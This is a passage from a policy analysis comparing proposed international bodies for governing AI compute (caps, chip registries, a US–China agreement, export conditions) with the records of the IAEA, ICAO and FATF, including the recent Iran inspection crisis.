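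The treaty also defines FLOP too narrowly, as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training with shorter numbers because it is faster, and on a literal reading that work would not count towards the cap. A drafter could easily correct this before ratification.

Enforcement would be much weaker than the ban. Governments would report their own large concentrations of hardware and negotiate "in good faith" over inspections and an international agency. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. The treaty lists no penalties. Its most original provision requires each state to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a dangerous training run. A government could adopt that idea without accepting the cap. Once established, the agency could lift the ban if it had compelling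 evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI safely.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, keep the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but give far more thought to enforcing it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to do it safely, which could take decades. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could carry out smaller ones freely. People could keep using today's AI, even if its training exceeded the limit. This exemption covers even fairly modest models such as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

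Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. They argue that neither country can usefully stop alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps two years into a pause by both countries. Other countries would join the agreement, but the Council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, while the United States and China would keep the right to verify each other's compliance independently.

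The coalition would begin by finding the world's AI chips. Intelligence services and police would combine sales records, electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers, and governments would gather the chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors there would need to tell whether a chip was running an existing model or training a new one. The agreement would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms would let people build more dangerous systems within the compute limit. Countries that refused to cooperate could face export controls, economic sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort the coalition would "disrupt" their development of superintelligence.

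This plan rests on an argument against standards bodies in general. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. If so, a certificate from the IAIO would only prove that a developer had followed a procedure that might not work. Someone who mainly fears theft or misuse need not accept this conclusion, since a standard that requires better security is useful even if nobody learns how to give AI human values. The choice between a standard and a ban therefore depends largely on which danger one takes more seriously.

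Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that governments would never tolerate such a risk from a nuclear plant. But the 10% is an opinion about something that has never happened, whereas nuclear regulators can draw on decades of operating records. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI and giving up the American lead, and that it could expose secrets or help authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

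*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which is closer to a set of tools than to a single institution. It is meant to ensure that the means of stopping large training runs are ready before anyone needs them. For instance, chips could require a licence that expires after a certain amount of computation, so that a regulator could halt them by declining to renew it. Experts would lower the ceiling on compute for training runs whenever a new model matched the performance of older ones with less compute.

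The design also includes production quotas. Chip-making countries would agree on how many advanced chips to make and divide the total among their manufacturers. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its production licence or its supply of essential tools. A separate council, convened by the G7, the OECD or the UN, would set the terms for exports, including limits on how many chips each buyer could have. The proposal does not specify how these bodies would relate to each other, or who would decide if they disagreed.

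Quotas on chip production would limit the supply for beneficial uses, such as helping hospitals read scans, as well as for dangerous training runs. They would not affect existing chips, so they could slow the growth of the largest runs without preventing runs at today's scale.

### The designs side by side

The table compares these designs with the Consortium. The last column gives the trigger, meaning the size of model, data centre or cluster at which the rules start to apply.

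| Design | Data | Standards | Verification | Sanctions | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Compute Governance Consortium | Owners report clusters, users and types of use | Responsible use and distribution of compute; not yet written | None | None | "Large-scale" clusters; no figure |
| Ho and colleagues: Advanced AI Governance Organization | Depends on the form of monitoring | Safety standards, with help in applying them | Optional: self-reports, audits of regulators or inspections | Optional: loss of access to AI or compute, import bans | Advanced AI that poses global risks; no figure |
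| Trager and colleagues: International AI Organization | Operators report chip purchases and frontier training; hardware registry optional | Licences for models, developers and data centres | Audits of national regulation | Import bans, and optionally export bans, by certified countries | For example, 10²⁴ FLOP or 1,000 chips |
| Belfield: International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Chip registry; reports on large data centres | Risk assessment, security and testing | Remote monitoring, later inspections | No large purchases of advanced chips | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time |
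| Miotti: global compute cap | States report large concentrations of hardware | Ban above the cap, regulation below it | Left to negotiation | Referral to the Security Council; no listed penalties | 10²¹ FLOP for regulation, 10²⁴ for the ban |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*: Pause Button | Chip production, sales, owners and cloud customers | Ceiling on training runs; quotas for makers and buyers | Audits, inspections and records kept by the chips | Fines, lost licences, trade bans, automatic shutdown | Adjustable ceiling; no fixed figure |
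| Scher and colleagues: US–China agreement | Location of existing and new AI chips | Ban on large runs and on some research | Monitored facilities, inspections and intelligence | Export controls, sanctions, visa bans, disruption | 10²² FLOP for approval, 10²⁴ for the ban |

A low trigger needs strong verification, because many more people own 320 chips than 32,000. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose a search for the world's chips that would involve intelligence services. Miotti's treaty has an equally low cap but leaves verification to later talks, so as it stands, it is the least workable design in the table.

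### What withholding chips can achieve

Belfield's design relies almost entirely on the threat of losing access to chips for enforcement. This threat is also an important part of the IAIO, the Pause Button and the US–China agreement. It works only if there are few suppliers, they act together, and the country they cut off cannot make enough chips itself.

In 2024 Belfield judged that smuggling was minor and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. China makes advanced chips without EUV machines, but it cannot make nearly enough to replace imports if Huawei produces only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States, as estimated.

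Whether 1% is small depends on the trigger. If American companies added capacity equal to five million H100s in a year, a quarter of the world's present stock, 1% of that would be 50,000 H100s. In one cluster, these chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days and one of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. The five million is an illustration, but any plausible figure would give a similar result. Withholding chips could not keep China below Miotti's cap, and probably could not prevent an occasional run of 10²⁶ FLOP there.

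The threat is much stronger at the frontier. Belfield thought that a run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030. On the same assumptions, that would take 32 million H100s for 90 days, which is more than the world now has. A country without imports could not keep up. This suits Belfield's proposal, because his threshold is meant to rise with the largest models, but it is less useful for keeping AI below a fixed level of danger. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. Withholding chips would then delay a dangerous capability without preventing it, which explains why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research.

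Belfield argues that countries cannot get around the controls by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date quickly. This is true for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but old chips still work, and a few hundred are enough to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Enforcing a fixed cap therefore requires someone to find the chips that suppliers have already sold.

The suppliers' willingness to act together is at least as doubtful as their technical lead. The United States alone has repeatedly changed its policy on chip exports since January 2025. A government asked to pass an AI law in return for chips would want a reliable supply, and it would have little reason to trust a promise that the next policy change in Washington could undo.

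The offer would be weaker still under the IAIO. Trager and colleagues describe certification as necessary but not sufficient for buying advanced chips, because suppliers would also apply their own criteria. China could change its laws, pass the audit and still receive no chips, so it would make more sense for it to spend the money on its own chip industry. Belfield acknowledges that export restrictions encourage smuggling and domestic production, but replies that today's controls already do so. A conditional offer could reduce the incentive to do either, but only if the buyer believed that meeting the conditions would allow it to buy chips.

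The United States might not want such an agreement either. Its remote-access rule already applies at about 750 H100s, close to the size of data centre that Trager and colleagues would license, and the US government can decide for itself who gets an exception. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would judge which countries qualified. If the agency approved a country that the United States distrusted, the US government would have to allow the sale or block it and undermine the agency's approval. In return, the United States would get better information and help closing loopholes, which it might value if other suppliers stopped following its lead.

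### Is this a cartel?

A small group of suppliers that agrees on who may buy a scarce product, and on what terms, looks a lot like a cartel. The production quotas in the Pause Button prompt the same comparison, since *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names the oil producers' organisation OPEC as one of its models. Limiting output would tend to raise the price of new chips and the value of existing clusters, which would most benefit the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Licences could also protect these companies, because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than newcomers can. Governments outside the group would certainly notice that two of the IAIO proposal's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, one of the five, though this does not discredit the design.

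Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty say it unfairly divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. Belfield thinks large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the Secure Chips Agreement for the same reason.

The usual reply is that the benefits would be shared. Belfield's agency would help countries gain skills and computing infrastructure. Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO or a separate body spread safe AI, and Scher and colleagues would offer members access to infrastructure for permitted uses. But none of them says how much anyone would receive or who would pay. Miotti's treaty has one sentence on the subject, which commits states to work in good faith towards "effective measures". The most developed plan is the Frontier AI Collaborative, but Ho and colleagues are themselves unsure that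 it would be a good way to help poorer countries, which often lack the education and infrastructure to use AI. Handing out general-purpose systems that people could misuse would also be risky.

A French government commission, whose recommendations Belfield reports, made the only proposal that names a sum. It called for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing in developing countries. The fund would be a start, but it is less than the cost of a single large data centre.

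A better reply is that, unlike a cartel, which keeps competitors out, these agreements would be open to any country that adopts the rules. This is convincing only if an independent body decides who has complied and the suppliers then sell to everyone who qualifies. Belfield's agreement comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. The IAIO meets only the first, because the suppliers would still decide whom to sell to. Production quotas cannot meet the second, because when the total is fixed, one country can have more chips only if another has fewer, even if both follow the rules.

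Defenders can also point out that the United States now restricts chips without offering most buyers a clear way to qualify. Belfield makes this argument about China, saying that current controls shut it out while the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give it a path back. The agreement would probably be an improvement for a country such as Saudi Arabia. The argument is less persuasive for China, because its path back would depend on the International AI Agency, which Belfield thinks is more likely to consist of American allies without China.

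## What does the International Atomic Energy Agency's record show?

Researchers who want international inspection of AI often cite the IAEA, the model for Belfield's AI agency. The IAEA has tried for longer than any other institution to count a dangerous technology inside countries that might not want it counted. It had 178 member states in 2023. It employs about 2,560 people, including roughly 200 inspectors, and has a regular budget of about $420 million. These figures come from Trevor Findlay's chapter in *Global Governance* (2024), a collection published by Microsoft, which a compute body would oversee.

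### Two jobs under one Statute

President Eisenhower proposed the agency at the UN in December 1953. Under his plan, countries with nuclear material would hand some of it over, and the agency would pass it on to others for medicine, farming and electricity. The Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in October 1956, requires the agency to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Findlay calls this a bargain in which countries accept checks in return for assistance.

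The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who handles the material, but only for projects that the agency assists or where the governments concerned ask for checks. The agency never became the clearing house that Eisenhower had in mind, because the United States and then the Soviet Union supplied other countries directly. As a result, the inspectors' broad rights covered little nuclear activity for years.

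A 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions. The outgoing Board gives seats to the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology and to the leading country of any region that the ten leave out. All the member states elect the rest for two-year terms. No country has a veto, and the Board needs a two-thirds majority for the budget and a simple majority for almost everything else, including a finding that a country has broken its obligations.

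### How inspectors check a declaration

Under the agency's safeguards, a government declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where. Each plant then keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. At the end of a period, the operator measures the stock and calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. They also study satellite images, published information and occasionally intelligence from member states.

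To decide how large a discrepancy matters, the agency uses the *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material can be used directly in a weapon, and within a year if it needs more processing first.

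These goals are hard to meet at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone could not reveal the theft of one significant quantity, which is why the agency also uses cameras and seals.

### Forty years of adding powers

The Statute came into force in July 1957, and at first governments accepted safeguards voluntarily or as a condition of a particular purchase. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which took effect in 1970, obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material. By 1972 the agency had a standard text for these "comprehensive" safeguards agreements.

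Inspectors still spent most of their time at sites that governments had declared. In 1997, after the discovery of a secret programme in Iraq, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt it must report on activities such as mining uranium and manufacturing enrichment equipment, and must let inspectors visit more places at short notice. The Protocol is voluntary. Most countries have adopted it, but Findlay's Microsoft chapter lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria among those that had not.

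The duties are also unequal. The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and they accept inspections only as far as they choose. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty but belong to the agency, so they can sit on the Board and judge countries that did join.

### Safety standards are mostly advice

The agency also writes safety standards for running reactors and protecting people from radiation. These are much closer to what the Consortium would produce. Under the Statute, they apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists. Other operators follow them only if their government decides they should.

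Binding treaties cover nuclear safety and security, but according to Findlay they commit governments only to making their best efforts. Countries report on themselves, attend review conferences and invite foreign experts to assess their plants. Governments expanded these arrangements after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but did not agree to compulsory inspections.

Findlay thinks the advice has worked to some extent, because countries have improved their performance after expert visits, but he gives no figures. He also warns that agreed standards tend to sink to what the least willing country will accept.

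Advice may be enough to prevent reactor meltdowns, because governments already want to avoid them on their own territory, but it will not stop a government that wants a bomb. Standards for computing power would involve both kinds of problem. Developers already want to protect their models from theft, and would probably welcome good guidance. They have much less reason to follow a standard that delays a training run while their rivals carry on.

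### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the NPT and had declared its research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited regularly and found the declared fuel in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council made it accept far wider inspections, which uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not been visiting. The teams dismantled the programme, and the agency began the reforms that led to the Additional Protocol.

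The agency had been checking whether Iraq's list was accurate, but it also needed to check whether the list was complete. It learned that the list was incomplete only because Iraq had lost a war.

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams, roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity. The inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In 1993 the agency asked to examine two places where it suspected that North Korea had hidden waste from this work. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions.

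North Korea left the agency in 1994. Under a deal with the United States that year, it froze its plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in 2002 and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had noticed the problem early, from tiny samples, but no government found a lasting way to act on their findings.

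### Iran

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme in Iran in the early 2000s. The agency investigated, and in 2006 its Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Negotiations eventually produced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The plan took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew in 2018.

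On 12 June 2025 the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States soon joined in. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that the agency has never seen the Isfahan plant and cannot confirm exactly where it is.

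The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it presents as the agency's own chronology in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). By this account, the agency withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but European governments restored the UN sanctions later that month and Iran stopped applying the agreement.

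The Europeans used a "snapback" clause. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, it provided that they would return after a complaint unless it voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The clause resembles the automatic trade bans that Trager and colleagues propose. It restored the sanctions but did not bring back the inspectors.

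A second war began on 28 February 2026. On 9 September, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to three, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstentions. The remaining member could not vote because it had not paid its dues.

Under the IAEA's Statute, its Board "shall" report a breach to the UN Security Council, but it put off reporting Iran three times in 15 months before doing so, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The report may well achieve nothing. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called it "an exercise in futility", since Russia and China can veto new sanctions.

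On 13 November 2026 the agency still did not know the whereabouts or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The first stock contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. That is consistent with the warning by the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it. Before June 2025, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily. In the autumn of 2026 they had recently seen only the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

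The agency therefore cannot rule out that someone has diverted the material, though this is not evidence that anyone did. Iran denies wanting a bomb. It was still a party to the NPT in late November 2026, although a powerful clerical body had called for a debate on leaving, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed the agency's findings within 18 months. The findings may not have caused the attacks, and a bombing campaign that starts one day after a vote was surely planned before the vote. Even so, a government might hesitate to send the location of its largest clusters to an international registry. Some strategists already suggest that rival powers could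 deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. But a 100-megawatt data centre is hard to hide, so an attacker would learn less from a registry than from a list of underground enrichment plants.

### Testing the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them compare AI chips with *fissile material*, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Both are physical, and few companies or countries can make them. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because inspectors can count them, whereas the plutonium plant in the example could lose 80 kg without noticing because its measurements are imprecise. But hidden chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.

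The amount of computation that chips can do also depends on how long they run, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long it has been stored. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 96,000 chips for a month or 8,000 chips for a year. A "significant quantity" of chips would therefore depend on how often inspectors came. The physics of a bomb does not change, but better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model, so the significant quantity of chips would also shrink over time.

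Enriching uranium resembles training an AI model in that each is the long, expensive step between a widely used input and a potentially dangerous product. In both cases, someone with an innocent purpose may do most of the work. Enriching uranium from 60% to the 90% used in weapons takes little additional work, and adapting a finished model takes far less compute than training it.

However, inspectors have much better tools for checking uranium than for checking AI. They can measure uranium's enrichment from a sample, and the traces found in Iran may be evidence of work that ended in 2003. A training run leaves no similar physical traces, so an inspector would need the computer's logs or the model itself. No test can yet measure a model's danger as reliably as a laboratory measures enrichment.

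The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on theft. Stealing 25 kg of highly enriched uranium leaves a 25 kg shortfall in the owner's accounts, but copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, leaves no shortfall because the owner still has them. The thief can also make any number of further copies. Hatz reports that this problem has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Standards for training could still be useful because they apply before there is anything to steal, but a register of chips would not help track the copies.

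Safeguards also rely on a fairly clear line between civil and military use, since a bomb has no peaceful use. Inspectors mainly check whether material has left a peaceful programme. The same AI model, however, might help both a hospital and an army, so a compute body could not define a violation simply as military use. It would need another definition, such as an unreported run or one without the required safety tests.

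Ownership also differs. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran almost the entire nuclear industry in the 1950s and still control nuclear weapons, as McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. The IAEA kept industry at a distance, which Findlay considers a flaw. He suggests the International Labour Organization as a model instead, because it represents employers and unions alongside governments. Microsoft would benefit from such an arrangement, but his suggestion has merit because companies hold most of the information a compute body would need.

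The comparison with the IAEA is weakest for the United States and China, the countries that matter most to any compute body. Both are among the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts from compulsory safeguards, so the IAEA has set no precedent for inspecting them against their will. Its evidence that countries will accept intrusive inspections comes mainly from those that had renounced nuclear weapons.

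### What the critics get right

Wasil's main objection is that the IAEA can verify whether countries comply and report those that don't, but relies on other governments to punish them. He finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher action in the Security Council.

He still sees some use in such bodies, because they give governments facts from a source they trust. He also argues that an AI agreement need not last forever. It might last 10, 30 or 50 years, during which researchers could learn how to control advanced AI. This argument works well for a temporary pause but less well for permanent standards.

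Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, supports an "IAEA for AI" but thinks it would not be enough. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, he argues that the agency had access and credibility and that few people doubted its main findings, yet there was a war anyway. His argument has become stronger since, because the agency also lost its access as a result of the war.

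Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. In AI, he expects the ten largest data centres to be easy to monitor and the top thousand to be very hard. The nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, whereas a company could switch off an important safety feature in minutes. He suggests that AI systems could help audit other AI systems, but admits that nobody knows which risks this would work for.

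He argues less persuasively that chips are easier to monitor than nuclear technology because there is only one TSMC and one ASML, but there are nine nuclear powers. This compares suppliers at an early stage with countries that obtained nuclear weapons over six decades, and there was only one nuclear power until August 1949.

The critics whom Belfield answers are right that governments agree less about the danger of AI than they did about nuclear weapons, but even in the nuclear case agreement was not enough. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and, according to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, saw it as a way to lock in the American lead. The same study argues that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both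 wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. China could easily see a plan to restrict chips as another Baruch Plan, since American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

The best technical defence Hatz reports is from Mauricio Baker, who studied how governments verified nuclear arms agreements. He argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as the nuclear cases that succeeded, if inspectors concentrate on chips and engineers prepare the methods in advance. Preparing those methods would be demanding, given how much engineering Ansari thinks is left to do.

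Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary, lessons from past failures and an easier way to discuss ambitious proposals. None of this requires AI to be much like a bomb. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but not an argument for building an IAEA for AI. Hatz reports that many of the authors think copying any one institution would be a mistake.

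### What a body without inspectors could borrow

The Consortium could copy much of the agency's reporting system. It could ask for an opening inventory in a standard form, then notice of every change. It could also adopt the "special report" that Iran must send the agency after events such as attacks or earthquakes. An owner would have to file one if, for example, a cluster burned down or chips disappeared.

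The IAEA's confidentiality rules would also carry over to an AI institution. The Statute forbids IAEA staff to disclose industrial secrets or take instructions from outside the agency, and the Consortium proposal has no equivalent. Such rules give only limited protection. After the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work in November 2026, Grossi had to write to Iran that his inspectors would try to protect what they learned.

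The IAEA's system of accounting for nuclear material is harder to copy without its inspectors. A registry that relied only on owners' reports would repeat the agency's mistake in Iraq, where it relied on the government to declare its nuclear sites. The Consortium could reduce this problem by also collecting manufacturers' sales figures, which would not require anyone to enter a data centre.

The agency's safety work is a much better model for the standards themselves than its safeguards are. The Consortium could publish guidance and send experts to any member that invited them. Findlay's experience of such visits suggests that they would help somewhat, mainly in areas such as security that developers and governments already want to improve. The IAEA also gives its members technical help in return for their cooperation. The Consortium would have no chips to offer, but it could at least train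 regulators in countries that lack them.

The IAEA acquired stronger powers after its founding, as supporters of a modest start may hope the Consortium would. But this took a separate treaty, a scandal and 40 years, and it left different countries with different duties. Findlay advises basing a new institution directly on its founding treaty to avoid such a patchwork. The Consortium's founders could also settle in advance how members would add inspections. Under the IAEA's Statute, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds have accepted it, and a country that objects may leave. The countries with the most compute would probably resist such a clause, since they could be outvoted on who enters their data centres.

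## How do aviation and financial bodies get their standards applied?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for air safety, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering. Both influence companies without visiting them. They rely on governments to write the standards into national law, check whether governments have done so, and leave any punishment to others. The Consortium would also have to work through national law, so ICAO and FATF are closer models for it than the IAEA's safeguards, under which inspectors visit nuclear plants.

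### Writing a standard for 193 countries

Delegates from 52 countries negotiated the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, in late 1944. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* covers civil aircraft but not military, customs or police aircraft. ICAO now has 193 member states and, by its own count, more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices. Members are expected to conform to a standard but only to try to follow a recommended practice.

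David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe how ICAO develops a standard in their chapter of Microsoft's collection. The ICAO Council, 36 countries elected by the full membership every three years, refers a safety problem to a commission of 19 aviation specialists. One of the commission's 17 technical panels writes a draft. Governments may recommend experts for this work, but the experts are not supposed to represent them. According to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, states and industry then comment on the draft before the commission finalizes it. The Council needs a two-thirds vote, or 24 countries, to adopt the standard. Members then have three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority (97) do.

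A government that does nothing has therefore accepted the standard. Changing the Convention itself is much harder, because at least two-thirds of the members must ratify an amendment and it binds only those that do. The founders put the technical rules in annexes, which ICAO can revise without amending the treaty. A compute body would need to be able to revise its thresholds the same way, though even that might be too slow. A new ICAO standard usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every six months, as they did until 2023, they would grow sixteenfold in that time.

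ICAO also has a sensible way of using industry's knowledge. Company experts help draft standards, but the Convention bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a country on the Council. A compute body would depend at least as heavily on company experts because, as Trager and colleagues note, a few private organisations have most of the expertise needed to write AI standards.

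### The right to differ

A government may depart from an ICAO standard that it cannot or will not follow. Article 38 of the Convention (as reproduced by the online law library PacLII) requires the government to tell ICAO how its own rules differ, either at once or, if ICAO has amended an existing standard, within 60 days. The Council then informs every other member.

Under Article 33, countries must accept each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the rules they were issued under are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. A country with weaker rules loses that guarantee, and others may refuse its aircraft. Heffernan and Schwartz think this gives governments a reason to meet the standards eventually.

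The Consortium proposal has no equivalent consequence for members that depart from a standard. Suppose its members agreed that developers must assess the risks of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and one member announced that it would apply the rule only above 10²⁷. The others would know about the difference, but that member would lose nothing by applying the weaker rule.

The founders could give countries a reason to adopt the standard by having members accept each other's risk assessments. A developer that had met the standard at home would not have to repeat the assessment abroad, while a developer from a country with a looser rule might need a separate one in every market. There is a precedent in electrical equipment. Trager and colleagues report that the International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs a system for testing such equipment, does not let countries test it a second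 time. Companies would probably like having their assessments accepted abroad, but this would do little for a developer with no foreign customers.

A government that accepts an ICAO standard must still write it into national law. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, had to go through its own rulemaking to adopt an ICAO standard on engine emissions, and public consultation can delay such rules. Delays seem to be widespread, because a working paper submitted to ICAO's Assembly proposed that the Council study why countries have trouble meeting the start dates of certain standards.

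### Auditing the regulators

ICAO has audited governments since 1999 and has collected data on 187 of them, according to *USOAP Insight* (2026), the newsletter of its audit programme. The auditors check whether a country has the laws, inspectors and technical knowledge to inspect its airlines and airports, but do not inspect these themselves. They publish a percentage score for each country.

ICAO reports that in 2025, after a quarter of a century of audits, the average government had 69% of what the auditors look for. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* gives an average of 68.67% for the audits of those years, and only 56.05% for accident investigation. In 2025 governments were weakest at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections, two of which depend heavily on money.

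The auditors are also stretched. In 2025 they carried out 20 audits and other activities, recorded 2,862 findings and closed 985. The backlog must have grown, though some delay is expected because governments need time to correct problems. At 20 a year, ICAO would take almost ten years to cover all its members. It managed almost 100 in the previous three years, but even at that rate it would take about six years. ICAO is considering whether old results should expire. If AI regulators were audited this rarely, the industry might change greatly between audits.

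A country can also score well on an audit by having procedures that nobody applies. Before introducing new audit questions in August 2026, ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a procedure is applied or only exists on paper. This doesn't show how common the problem is, but ICAO evidently takes it seriously. A compute body that audited national AI regulators would face the same problem from the start, because passing a law that requires risk assessments is much easier than judging whether the assessments are any good.

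Flying is very safe despite the mediocre scores. In 2025, airlines made 38 million flights and had four fatal accidents, which killed 387 people, 260 of them in a single accident. One possible explanation is that low-scoring countries have few flights, so an average across governments is a poor measure of the typical passenger's risk. Another is that much of the safety comes from a wider network of national regulators, airlines, airports and industry associations, which Trager and colleagues credit after interviewing a senior British aviation safety official.

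Aviation regulators can measure their success by counting accidents. ICAO's standards for flight recorders also help investigators find out why an aircraft crashed, and that knowledge can go into the next standard. A compute body would have no such measure of success. If nobody used an AI model to make a pathogen in a given year, the standards might have prevented it, or nobody might have tried.

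### How one country's audit becomes another's sanction

ICAO cannot close a route or fine an airline. Its Assembly can suspend a country's vote after a formal dispute, but governments rarely bring disputes to ICAO. The effective penalties come from countries with large markets.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) independently assesses whether other governments meet ICAO standards and puts each in Category 1 (compliant) or Category 2 (not compliant). In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican airlines' flights under their own codes. The FAA also sent experts to help Mexico's regulator, and restored Category 1 in September 2023.

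The European Union keeps a list of airlines it considers unsafe and bans them from its airspace. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

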